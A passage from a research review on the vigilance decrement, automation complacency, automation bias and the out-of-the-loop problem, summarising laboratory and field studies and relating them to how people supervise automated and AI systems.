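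Newer experiments avoid the problem by varying how obvious the signal is. If people sometimes miss even the most obvious signals, they must be having lapses. If they catch those but need a larger difference than before to report the others, their criterion has probably become stricter. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared how 99 young adults performed in the first and last parts of a watch, and found evidence of a stricter criterion, more lapses and a loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2023) applied the method to existing data from 553 people. It also found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but the evidence for a loss of sensitivity disappeared. McCarley and Yamani have since moved towards that view. Their 2026 paper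 with three colleagues, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found changes in the criterion, in lapses and in how often people guessed, but not in sensitivity.

The balance of evidence has therefore shifted towards lapses and reluctance to respond, at least for the tasks studied in this way. Lapses are more dangerous in a supervisor, because a person whose attention has lapsed may miss even an obvious failure, which a person who is only reluctant to respond would still report.

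### Why the decline happens

Psychologists have proposed many causes. One traditional explanation is that a dull task provides too little stimulation to keep people alert. This fits Klein and Feltmate's report that caffeine reduced a similar decline in jumping spiders and that stimulants reversed one in rats. But people rate monitoring as highly demanding, which they should not do if they were simply underloaded. Measurements of blood flow to the brain also count against the explanation. In a 1998 experiment that Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman describe, people compared the lengths of lines for 30 minutes while an ultrasound device on a headband measured how fast blood was flowing to the brain. Blood flow fell along with detection. It stayed level in people who looked at the same lines for 30 minutes without having to do anything, which was presumably even duller.

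Robertson's idea of mindlessness is hard to reconcile with the same workload ratings and with the worried thoughts that Grier's students reported. Its supporters point out that absent-minded people do worse on the reversed task. Grier and colleagues reply that in an earlier experiment absent-minded people did as well as others on a standard task but found it harder, which suggests they were making more effort. This is good evidence that people make some effort during a watch, but weaker evidence against brief lapses, since someone who repeatedly loses and regains focus could easily describe the session as hard work.

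Many researchers prefer the theory that attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources, which continuous monitoring uses up faster than the brain can restore them. If so, monitoring should feel demanding, and tasks that rely on memory should tire people more. In the blood-flow experiment, flow was higher when people had to compare the lines with a remembered length, which is consistent with the theory. However, blood flow to the brain would also fall if people were choosing to make less effort, so the experiment is not conclusive.

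*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) tested whether rest or a change of task restores attention. In the study, 266 students watched for ovals that appeared slightly further than usual from the centre of a screen. After a short spell, some rested for just under two minutes, some switched to watching for a particular letter, and some carried on. All three groups then watched for ovals. Sensitivity, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.915 to 0.931 among those who rested. It fell from 0.910 to 0.886 among those who watched for letters, almost the same drop as among those who carried on. If monotony were the main problem, the change of task should have helped more.

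The students who switched tasks did get some relief as measured by response time. Their responses slowed by 33 milliseconds, compared with 70 for those who carried on and 18 for those who rested. The resource theory predicts this order if the two tasks draw on some of the same resources. But the differences in sensitivity were small, and Helton and Russell measured it with A′, which can fall when people merely become stricter about reporting a signal, according to simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe.

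It is also not obvious how the resource theory explains recovery without rest. Mackworth's watchers, for example, improved as soon as they received an encouraging telephone call. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which sensitivity fell much less among people who received regular feedback on their performance (effect size 0.40) than among those who received none (1.09).

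Results like these have led some psychologists to think that people's attention drifts to something more rewarding. In one version of this idea, people still have enough attention but become less able to keep it on the task. In another, people continually weigh the value of the task against whatever else they could be thinking about, and the task gradually comes to seem less worthwhile. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites new studies in which thoughts unrelated to the task became more frequent as performance declined. When people were more motivated or more interested, their minds wandered less and their performance held up better.

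This explanation does not easily account for all the findings either. Grier's students reported more thoughts about how badly they might be doing, which hardly seem more rewarding than watching. The prospect of a danger zone should have made watching seem more worthwhile, but it did not help Mackworth's watchers. The wish to think about something else does not by itself explain why rest helped Helton and Russell's students more than a different task did.

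Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to cover every case, and Lupiáñez and colleagues largely agree. The evidence is strongest against the idea that monitoring is easy and people do it badly only because they don't make the effort. It does not yet show whether people run short of mental resources or grow less willing to use them, because both would make monitoring tiring and improve with rest.

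### Bainbridge's half-hour

Later evidence shows a different pattern from the one suggested by Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which came from Mackworth's experiments. The limit suggests that people watch well for half an hour and then watch poorly.

Teichner reviewed 37 studies from 1950 to 1971 and concluded that most of the decline happens within the first 30 minutes. The decline was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, and was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals, such as a clock hand, and Teichner attributed this to tired eyes.

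On some tasks the decline comes much sooner. Helton and Russell chose their task because it produces a decline in less than five minutes. Teichner pointed out that earlier researchers could easily miss such rapid changes because they often averaged their results over 10, 20 or 30 minutes. If detection falls quickly during the first ten minutes, the average for the first half-hour won't show most of the fall.

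Teichner also thought poorly of the studies, because few had properly established how well people could detect the signals before the watch began. Without that baseline, it was hard to tell how much of their ability they had lost. Still, the evidence shows that people settle at a lower level of performance, not that they become useless as monitors after half an hour. Whether that level is good enough depends on how serious a missed signal would be. Bainbridge drew practical advice from the half-hour claim, which was to provide an alarm for basic monitoring, and this remains sensible whenever a single miss could be disastrous.

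### From the laboratory to real jobs

Most people in these experiments did an unfamiliar job for an hour or less, with little at stake. It is hard to say whether this makes the decline look too large or too small. Professionals have more practice, and Teichner cites two studies in which practice considerably reduced the number of missed signals. But Teichner also suspected, based only on the experience of taking part in such experiments, that people become less motivated each time they repeat the task, and professionals may have repeated it for years.

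Signals are also much rarer in many jobs than in the laboratory. Grier and colleagues note that laboratory signals typically make up 2% to 5% of what people see. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 readings of the images that the AI had rated low-risk. Laboratory results suggest that people would be far less ready to report a signal at that rate, but no hour-long experiment could reproduce such a low rate. A person who saw 20 images a minute for 50 minutes would need five sessions, on average, to see one signal.

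Some features of real work may protect attention. Teichner noted that situations with several kinds of signal, or with more surrounding activity, tended to show less decline than the simple displays researchers preferred. An operator in a control room or cockpit usually has more to do than watch a single pointer. The other tasks could reduce boredom, but they also compete for the operator's attention.

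Some evidence comes from workplaces. Klein and Feltmate describe a review by John Swets of about 30 studies from the 1970s, around half of them industrial. People consistently became stricter about what they reported as time passed. A loss of sensitivity was less common, and was about 20% where it occurred. These findings suggest that something like the laboratory effect occurs in industrial inspection, and that inspectors who miss faults late in a session can often still recognise them.

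Driving fits the laboratory model less well. Cabrall et al. (2016) compared the classic vigilance experiments with published ones on drivers and found little overlap between the tasks, as well as major differences between simulator and on-road studies. Drivers steer, brake and look for many different hazards, so results from people waiting for a clock hand to skip may have little relevance to ordinary driving. They may be more relevant to drivers who let the car steer and brake.

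Researchers need plenty of false alarms to measure sensitivity accurately, so they make signals faint or common, or ask people to state their confidence after every item. Each of these changes makes the task less like a real watch, in which signals are rare and false alarms may be rarer still. Harry Jerison, one of the field's early researchers, objected for this reason when a colleague suggested changing the task to produce more false alarms. He thought the lack of false alarms might be part of what researchers needed to explain.

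### Checking the work of AI systems

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task that poor attention, motivation or training can make harder. This is a reasonable start, but the vigilance decrement may affect some kinds of AI supervision much more than others.

A guard watching alerts from an AI camera system, or a driver watching an automated car, sees events that come and go at a pace set by the machine or the world. This is fairly close to Mackworth's test. Someone checking a drafted letter or a piece of code can slow down, go back or take a break, and an error stays on the page. If Broadbent was right that performance does not decline for lasting signals, a brief lapse in attention should be less likely to make this person miss an error.

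Reading at one's own pace does not remove the other problems. A reader who rarely finds a mistake has reason to become less suspicious, and can move through a page without taking it in. Unlike Mackworth's watchers, the reader can also check less and finish sooner.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI agents adjusted how closely they checked an agent's work according to the stakes, their available time, their interest and how much they trusted the AI. One participant described deliberately engaging less when a task did not deserve more effort, which is closer to a decision about whether checking is worth the time than to a failure of attention. Others had begun to check less without noticing it at the time. Their experience looks more like the drift that vigilance researchers describe, although the evidence is people's own accounts, not measurements of what they missed.

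Stable performance can also be misleading. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which people searched for undersea threats with automatic cues while going longer and longer without sleep. They kept catching about 80% of the threats. But they also raised false alarms on about 80% of the harmless items at first and about 72% later, so even at the start they had little ability to tell the two apart. The experiment tracked hours awake rather than time on the task, and it had no sessions without cues when people were most tired.

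*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes a more direct measurement for AI agents, tracking whether users disagree with an agent less often over time. A falling rate would be hard to interpret by itself, because the agent might have improved, or the user might have become more reluctant to object or stopped reading properly. Researchers could distinguish improvement from the other two explanations by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the user catches.

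## Why people check less when they have other work

Mackworth's and Grier's participants only had to watch. Most people who supervise a machine also have other work, often because an employer installed the machine to free them for it. This can lead to automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants and so missing its failures. The experiments point more to competition for attention than to the smugness or neglect that the word "complacency" suggests.

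### A simulated flight with an automatic fault detector

Aviation investigators used the term "complacency" before anyone had tested the idea, and a NASA manual for coding incidents defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance.

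Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation that ran on a personal computer. They did two of its three tasks by hand. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the middle of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep the aircraft's two main fuel tanks at the right level. A computer routine did the third task, which was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges and correct any that went wrong.

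An earlier report from the same laboratory, on an experiment with 24 adults, describes the procedure in more detail (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*). Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position. If the routine detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. If the routine missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. The groups differed in how many malfunctions the routine caught.

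| Reliability of the routine | Caught by the routine, of 16 | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 | 7 |
| Variable, changing every ten minutes | 14 or 9 | 2 or 7 |

The researchers told people to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges. They also said the monitoring routine was not completely reliable, and that people had to supervise it and deal with anything it missed.

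In the first ten minutes, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable made no statistically significant difference to how many of its missed malfunctions people caught. In every later ten-minute period, people caught more when reliability was variable. The detection rate with variable reliability passed 80% after the fourth period, while the rate with constant reliability stayed low. The 1993 article describes detection as substantially worse with constant reliability after about 20 minutes.

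The number of failures cannot explain the gap, because people in both arrangements faced an average of four or five malfunctions every ten minutes. The researchers proposed that people form a fixed idea of a device when they first meet it, and keep that idea as long as the device keeps behaving the same way. On this account, people never formed a fixed idea of a routine whose performance kept changing.

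Surprisingly, when the automated routine's reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference. People whose routine missed seven malfunctions in 16 were apparently no better at catching the ones it missed than people whose routine missed two. The experiment divided 24 people among four arrangements (constant high reliability, constant low, variable starting high and variable starting low), so it could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. Still, its results don't support the idea that only very reliable machines make people complacent.

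For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off without warning, so participants had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each period themselves. Those who had worked with a routine of constant reliability caught more than they had before, but still fewer than the other participants. Supervising the routine for at least an hour and a half had left them slower to recover, even when it had plainly stopped working.

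Even the better routine failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than most equipment in everyday use. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran an experiment, published in 1996, in which the automation failed only once per session. People with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who only monitored, and failures late in the session were harder to catch than early ones.

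### When monitoring was the only task

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also had people supervise the automated gauges with no other task. These people detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

This result rules out two explanations for the misses: that the pointers were hard to read, and that people didn't understand the routine could fail. Boredom is also an unlikely cause, since only watching four gauges is duller than watching them while flying and moving fuel. The good performance is compatible with the vigilance decrement because the pointers gave a lasting signal, staying out of place for up to ten seconds.

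Detection suffered when people had other tasks and a machine usually took care of the gauges. The other tasks alone were not enough to impair monitoring. During practice, people did all three tasks by hand, including monitoring the gauges, and both groups detected malfunctions at a similar, high rate. Once the machine took over the gauges, people seem to have moved their attention to the tasks they still had to do by hand.

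Supervising the automated routine was still a third task, though an employer might count only the other two. The better routine removed 14 of every 16 key presses, but a person who wanted to catch every malfunction it missed would still have to look at the gauges as often as before, because nothing else would reveal which ones those were. People supervised the routine well only when they had time.

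Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues saw something similar in another experiment, in which a computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time. Tracking improved when the computer managed the gauges or the fuel, so automation freed some attention. The researchers also asked people to watch for small lapses in the computer's work, such as a slow drift of the target, and report them afterwards. People reported 50% of the lapses in tracking, 40% of those in gauge monitoring and 25% of those in fuel management. These figures depend on what people remembered as well as what they noticed, but they suggest that much of the freed attention went to the manual tasks instead of supervision.

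If people whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures because they paid more attention to the gauges, their tracking or fuel management should have suffered, but the researchers found no significant difference in either. These people may have had attention to spare, in which case the others were not simply overloaded. Or the decline may have been too small to detect in so few people. The experiments show that the effect requires other work, at least in this simulation, but not that people simply do one task better by doing another worse.

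### Missed events and wrong instructions

Many automated systems also tell people what to do. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied what happens when such a system is wrong, and her report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the results. The researchers used the term automation bias for relying on a system's advice, or its silence, without weighing other evidence. This can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, or a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

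In one experiment, 80 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago kept a target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press particular buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers told those students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

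Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gave wrong instructions on six events. Students followed it on an average of 3.92 of them, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Almost a quarter followed it all six times.

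The omission errors are informative because students without an aid almost never missed the same events on the same screen. But the aid also improved performance overall. Students with it gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other twelve. At those rates, an aid that made the same mix of mistakes would have to be wrong on about one event in five before students did better without it, assuming that all errors matter equally. In an aircraft they do not, and wrongly shutting down an engine could outweigh the benefit of many prompt button presses.

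The students with the aid were more accurate, but the aid apparently did not reduce their workload. They found the tasks as difficult as the other students did, reported as much effort, and were no better at tracking. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought its failures were more frequent made fewer. These are correlations from a questionnaire that students filled in after the trials, so their behaviour may have shaped their answers.

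Skitka then tested several apparently sensible remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. A second crew member, who was also supposed to monitor, made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid. Training had a partial effect:

| What students learned in training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
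| They must check them | 3.31 |
| They must check them, and people tend to rely too much on such aids | 2.59 |

Only the fullest explanation clearly reduced commission errors, by about a third compared with the ordinary training. It did not reduce omission errors. This makes some sense, because a wrong instruction gives a person a specific moment to check, while avoiding an omission error requires looking at the instruments without any prompt.

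### Complacency and bias as a problem of attention

Complacency and automation bias come from separate lines of research, the first on how people monitor machines and the second on how they make decisions with a machine's help. The two overlap, because someone who misses a gauge reading that the aid didn't flag has also failed to monitor the aid. Parasuraman and Riley classed both monitoring failures and decision biases as "misuse", meaning overreliance on automation.

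The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposes a single model of complacency and bias. It gives attention the central role and treats both as results of an interaction between the person, the situation and the machine. The flight simulation illustrates how these factors can combine. How closely people watched depended on their other tasks, whether the machine's reliability was steady or changing, and what they had learned from earlier failures.

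The review found that both experts and beginners become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem. Expertise might make the manual work easier, but an expert still cannot look at both tasks at once, and long experience with a reliable machine gives them more reason to look elsewhere. For example, experienced air traffic controllers found a particular conflict more easily without an inaccurate aid than with it.

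Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka's results support the point about training if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even her best-trained students followed more than two wrong instructions in six. But a reduction of a third would be useful in most workplaces, so the conclusion should not discourage employers from explaining the problem to their staff.

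An attention-based model predicts that people who follow wrong advice have usually not looked at the evidence against it. Someone who looks and still follows the advice has instead misjudged which source to trust. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a way to tell these two mistakes apart. People supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule while an aid diagnoses its faults. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis are hidden until the person clicks on them, and each then stays visible for ten seconds. The researchers can therefore see whether someone opened the two to four readings needed to check most faults.

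In earlier studies with this simulation, between 21% and 75% of people accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Only a minority of people who checked fully accepted the wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were more inclined to skip the check.

Even a full check did not guarantee that people would catch wrong advice. In their experiments, Manzey and colleagues found three ways people came to accept it. Some checked only part of the evidence, some saw the contradictory readings but discounted them, and others opened the right readings without taking them in, which the researchers compared to looking without seeing. A log of which pages or files a supervisor opened would reveal incomplete checks, but not whether the supervisor had taken in the contents.

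The researchers also found that seeing the aid fail affected people more than an equivalent experience of it working well. This is encouraging for training that lets people see an aid fail, but may be less so for everyday supervision, where good experiences can outnumber failures by hundreds to one.

Evidence is mixed on whether aids that do more of the task make the bias worse. In a 2001 study that Manzey and colleagues describe, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and worst with the version that made recommendations. They often followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. But in the life-support simulation, 56 engineering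 students relied on the aid to a similar extent whether it only diagnosed faults, also listed the necessary actions, or carried them out on approval. Despite the over-reliance, the aids lowered the students' workload and improved their performance on both the main and the secondary tasks.

### When checking less is sensible

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the concept of complacency as researchers had been using it. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in safety investigations, quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They thought the real fault might be poor system design.

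Someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even the best schedule leaves gaps in which failures go unseen. A missed failure therefore does not by itself show that the person checked too little. To show that, a researcher must work out how often the person should have checked and find that they checked less often.

One simple standard is the rule for checking drafted letters, with the time for repairs left out. A check is worthwhile if

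p·q·L > c,

where p is the chance that the machine has made an error, q is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss that catching it would avoid, and c is the cost of checking, which now has to include whatever happens to the person's other work in the meantime.

Suppose a technician in a hospital laboratory can check each result from an automatic blood analyser. A check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through leads to 300 minutes of repeated tests and phone calls. If one result in 50 is wrong, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 300 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worth the 2 minutes it takes. As the analyser improves, the saving falls in proportion to the error rate.

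| Wrong results | Average saving from a check | Worth 2 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 4.8 minutes | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 2.4 minutes | Yes |
| 1 in 200 | 1.2 minutes | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 seconds | No |

Checking breaks even when one result in 120 is wrong, so a technician who stops checking when the analyser's error rate drops from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 is acting sensibly by this standard. The average time lost per result to checks and missed errors falls from 3.2 minutes to 1.5. But the number of wrong results that reach doctors rises from 4 per 1,000 to 5 per 1,000, because nobody is catching the analyser's errors any more.

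Other work can make checking less worthwhile even when the machine's error rate stays the same. If urgent samples are waiting, 2 minutes of checking might do as much harm as 4 minutes would on a quiet day. If the technician also hurries and catches only 60% of errors, the value of a check at an error rate of 1 in 50 falls from 4.8 minutes to 3.6, which is less than 4, so the check is no longer worthwhile. A busy person who checks less may be responding correctly to the greater harm from time spent checking and the lower value of each check.

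If a wrong result might lead to a dangerous transfusion, and the hospital treats that as equivalent to losing 10,000 minutes of work, a 2-minute check is worthwhile even when only one result in 1,000 is wrong. But the technician may not bear that loss personally, and faces the consequences of falling behind immediately. So the hospital and the technician can apply the same rule and disagree about whether the check is worthwhile.

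*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) develops a standard of this kind for a flight simulation with one automated task. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. This is consistent with the formula. If a glance at the automation does very little harm compared with missing a failure, it is worthwhile at every level of reliability in the experiment, even as p falls.

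When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but improved over time. Complacency should have made their monitoring worse as they grew used to the machine, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance. People might instead have needed time to learn how to divide their attention well.

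The objection holds against any study that infers a bad attitude from a count of missed failures, but it is weaker as an explanation of all the results. If people had been weighing the chance of an error, those whose routine missed seven of 16 malfunctions should have been at least as watchful as those whose routine missed two, and probably more so, but they caught no larger a share of the malfunctions it missed. Skitka's students thought that their aid announced only 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. This gave them reason to check more than necessary, but they still missed about two in five of the events that it failed to announce.

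Neither experiment can settle the question, though, because it is hard to say how large L, the loss from a miss, was. A student who misses a pointer on a screen loses almost nothing, so by a strict calculation hardly any check would have been worth the effort. The only reason to treat misses as serious was the researchers' instructions, and in the study that preceded the 1993 one, the instructions also told people to focus on the other tasks.

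The formula is more useful to a system designer as a way of deciding what people should check. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, model a program that sorts a batch of cases into two classes and passes some of them to a person for a fresh, final decision. They assume the person's performance gets worse as the number of cases grows. For a given number, the best policy is to pass on the cases in which a human decision would reduce the expected cost most. Choosing how many to pass on is harder, because one more case can make the person worse at all the others. In the laboratory, checking a twenty-first blood result could be worthwhile by itself and still do harm if it lowered the technician's chance of catching errors in the first twenty.

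## How supervisors lose touch with the work

A supervisor can look at the right gauge at the right time and still miss a fault, because a reading looks wrong only to someone who knows roughly what it should be. People who do a task by hand pick up much of this knowledge as they go, but those who watch a machine do it often know less about the current state of the work, which makes it harder to notice a failure and to take over after one. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, where the loop is the cycle of acting, seeing the result and adjusting the next action.

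In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) divides the problem into three failures. The supervisor may not notice that something is wrong, may not understand what is wrong, or may no longer have the manual skill to fix it. The first two can happen within a single shift, while skills usually take longer to fade.

### From fewer actions to slower diagnosis

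A helmsman who steers by hand constantly tests how the ship responds. If holding the course takes more rudder than it did ten minutes ago, he can tell without looking at an instrument that the wind or current has probably changed. When an autopilot makes the same corrections, he may not feel them. People also remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only seen. Psychologists call this the "generation effect", and Wickens thinks it partly explains why supervisors understand less of what is going on.

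Automation can remove other feedback. Lee and Seppelt report that when paper mills automated, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. The new displays may also replace raw readings with a summary, which is easier to follow when everything is working but may leave out the details a person needs to find a fault.

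When people act less and get less feedback, their picture of the situation can go out of date without their noticing. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the failure. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the ocean. A pilot flying by hand would have had to make the corrections and would probably have wondered why they were needed.

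A person who notices a problem then has to work out what the machine has been doing. Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, describes how long this took the crew of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia. They meant to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which their map marked with an R, so they entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. The aircraft was descending all this time, and the crew had turned back towards their course when the ground-proximity alarm went off.

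The Cali crew had just accepted a different runway, and preparing for it also contributed to the delay. But if they had turned the aircraft themselves, they would have known which way it had turned and why, instead of having to work this out while flying.

### Experiments on doing and watching

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to decisions. After the program failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was happening and what would come next. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris cautiously suggested that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through information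 to passively receiving it. The link between awareness and delay does not by itself show that one caused the other.

In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman compared controlling air traffic with only monitoring it. Certified air traffic controllers worked with the same simulated traffic in two roles. As active controllers, they looked for aircraft on course to come too close together and gave instructions to keep them apart. As passive monitors, they only clicked a button when they noticed such a conflict, because under "free flight" the pilots would resolve it. The traffic averaged 11 aircraft in the easier version and 17 in the harder one.

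According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a summary of the experiment, controllers detected conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead when in control and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring. The difference came entirely from heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes. Controllers missed about 65% of conflicts in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic, but their role did not significantly affect how many they missed. They remembered 17% of the aircraft's altitudes as active controllers and 6% as monitors, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

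Monitors were slower even though they had no conflicts to resolve, and they rated their workload about as high as active controllers did. Overload is therefore an unlikely explanation. Motivation is harder to rule out, because a controller who has to separate two aircraft has good reason to find the conflict early, while one who only has to click a button can wait until the conflict is certain. The monitors were also watching human pilots, and the experiment did not test whether people watch machines in the same way.

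Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, studied which parts of a task people can hand over to a computer without harm. They divided a task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out, and tested ten ways of sharing these jobs between person and computer. Thirty people took part. Kaber and Endsley give more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, and they needed a strategy because there were too many to catch. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times, and each time the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about what was happening.

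While the automation worked, students gained most when the computer carried out the actions they had chosen. When the automation failed, the same help made it harder to recover. Students who had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process were the slowest to recover. Kaber and Endsley think these students had been concentrating on future boxes and had stopped watching the current ones.

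Students understood the state of the task better, and had a lower workload, when the computer did some or all of the choosing, so more automation does not always leave people less informed. Having one less decision to make may have given them more time to look at the screen. Yet they also recovered slowly in one of these conditions, where the computer made the choice and worked through a queue. Knowing what is going on is therefore partly separate from being ready to act, and a display that improves awareness may not improve readiness.

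### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more of one function or also took on later functions, such as deciding and acting. More automation was associated with better performance and lower workload while the machine worked, but worse performance once it failed. Wickens compares this to a taller tree falling harder and calls it the lumberjack effect.

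The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation averaged 0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. Only nine of the 18 studies measured performance after a complete breakdown. Wickens describes the accompanying loss of situation awareness as weak but statistically significant, and notes that the correlation does not show that this loss caused the poor performance.

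The harm was greatest when automation moved from helping people understand a situation to helping them decide what to do. In one of the 18 experiments, which Wickens describes in the talk, people moved a simulated robot arm by hand, by following a guidance line, or by letting an autopilot follow the line. The guidance was perfect for six trials. In the seventh, it led the arm into a table, and the warning that should have sounded near an obstacle also failed. The autopilot gave the best results in the first six trials and the worst in the seventh. Following the line without the autopilot also gave better results than manual control in the first six trials, and performance suffered little when the line was wrong.

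A larger fall does not necessarily make more automation a bad choice. Suppose it saves b minutes on each job that goes well and adds H minutes to the cost of each failure. If the chance of failure is p, it is worthwhile when

(1 − p)·b > p·H.

If automation saves 3 minutes per job but adds 600 minutes to each failure, it breaks even at about one failure in 200 jobs. On average, it saves about 2.4 minutes per job if one job in 1,000 fails and loses about 3 minutes per job if one in 100 fails.

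The more serious doubt is whether the effect occurs in complex workplaces at all. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, and that one of these gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They report that the four provide little evidence for the predicted pattern. They think the results may predict how people handle simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that running a nuclear plant is a different kind of task. They also doubt that designers can rank real systems by degree of automation. Several airlines tried to base their policies on a fixed scale of levels but gave up, because pilots switch features on and off in many combinations.

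In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect's predictions on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. They found that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. More automation did not have the expected effect on workload or on performance after a failure.

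In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply published the same year, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object that the automation never failed. The automation was a computer system that helped operators work through procedures, and the "failure" was a plant valve that did not close. A working assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve, and a more capable one might help more. The test of awareness asked operators how important various readings were, which a well-trained operator could answer without knowing the current readings. Wickens and colleagues add that the study did not measure routine performance, may have had too few crews to detect an effect, and played down the operators' own ratings, which did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

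The objection about the valve is strong, because the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when people lose help they have come to depend on. But it does not answer the criticism of the earlier evidence, and Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect extends to complex work. Sarter and Schroeder's study of icing aids offers some support from professionals, since wrong advice harmed pilots' performance most when the aid also recommended what to do.

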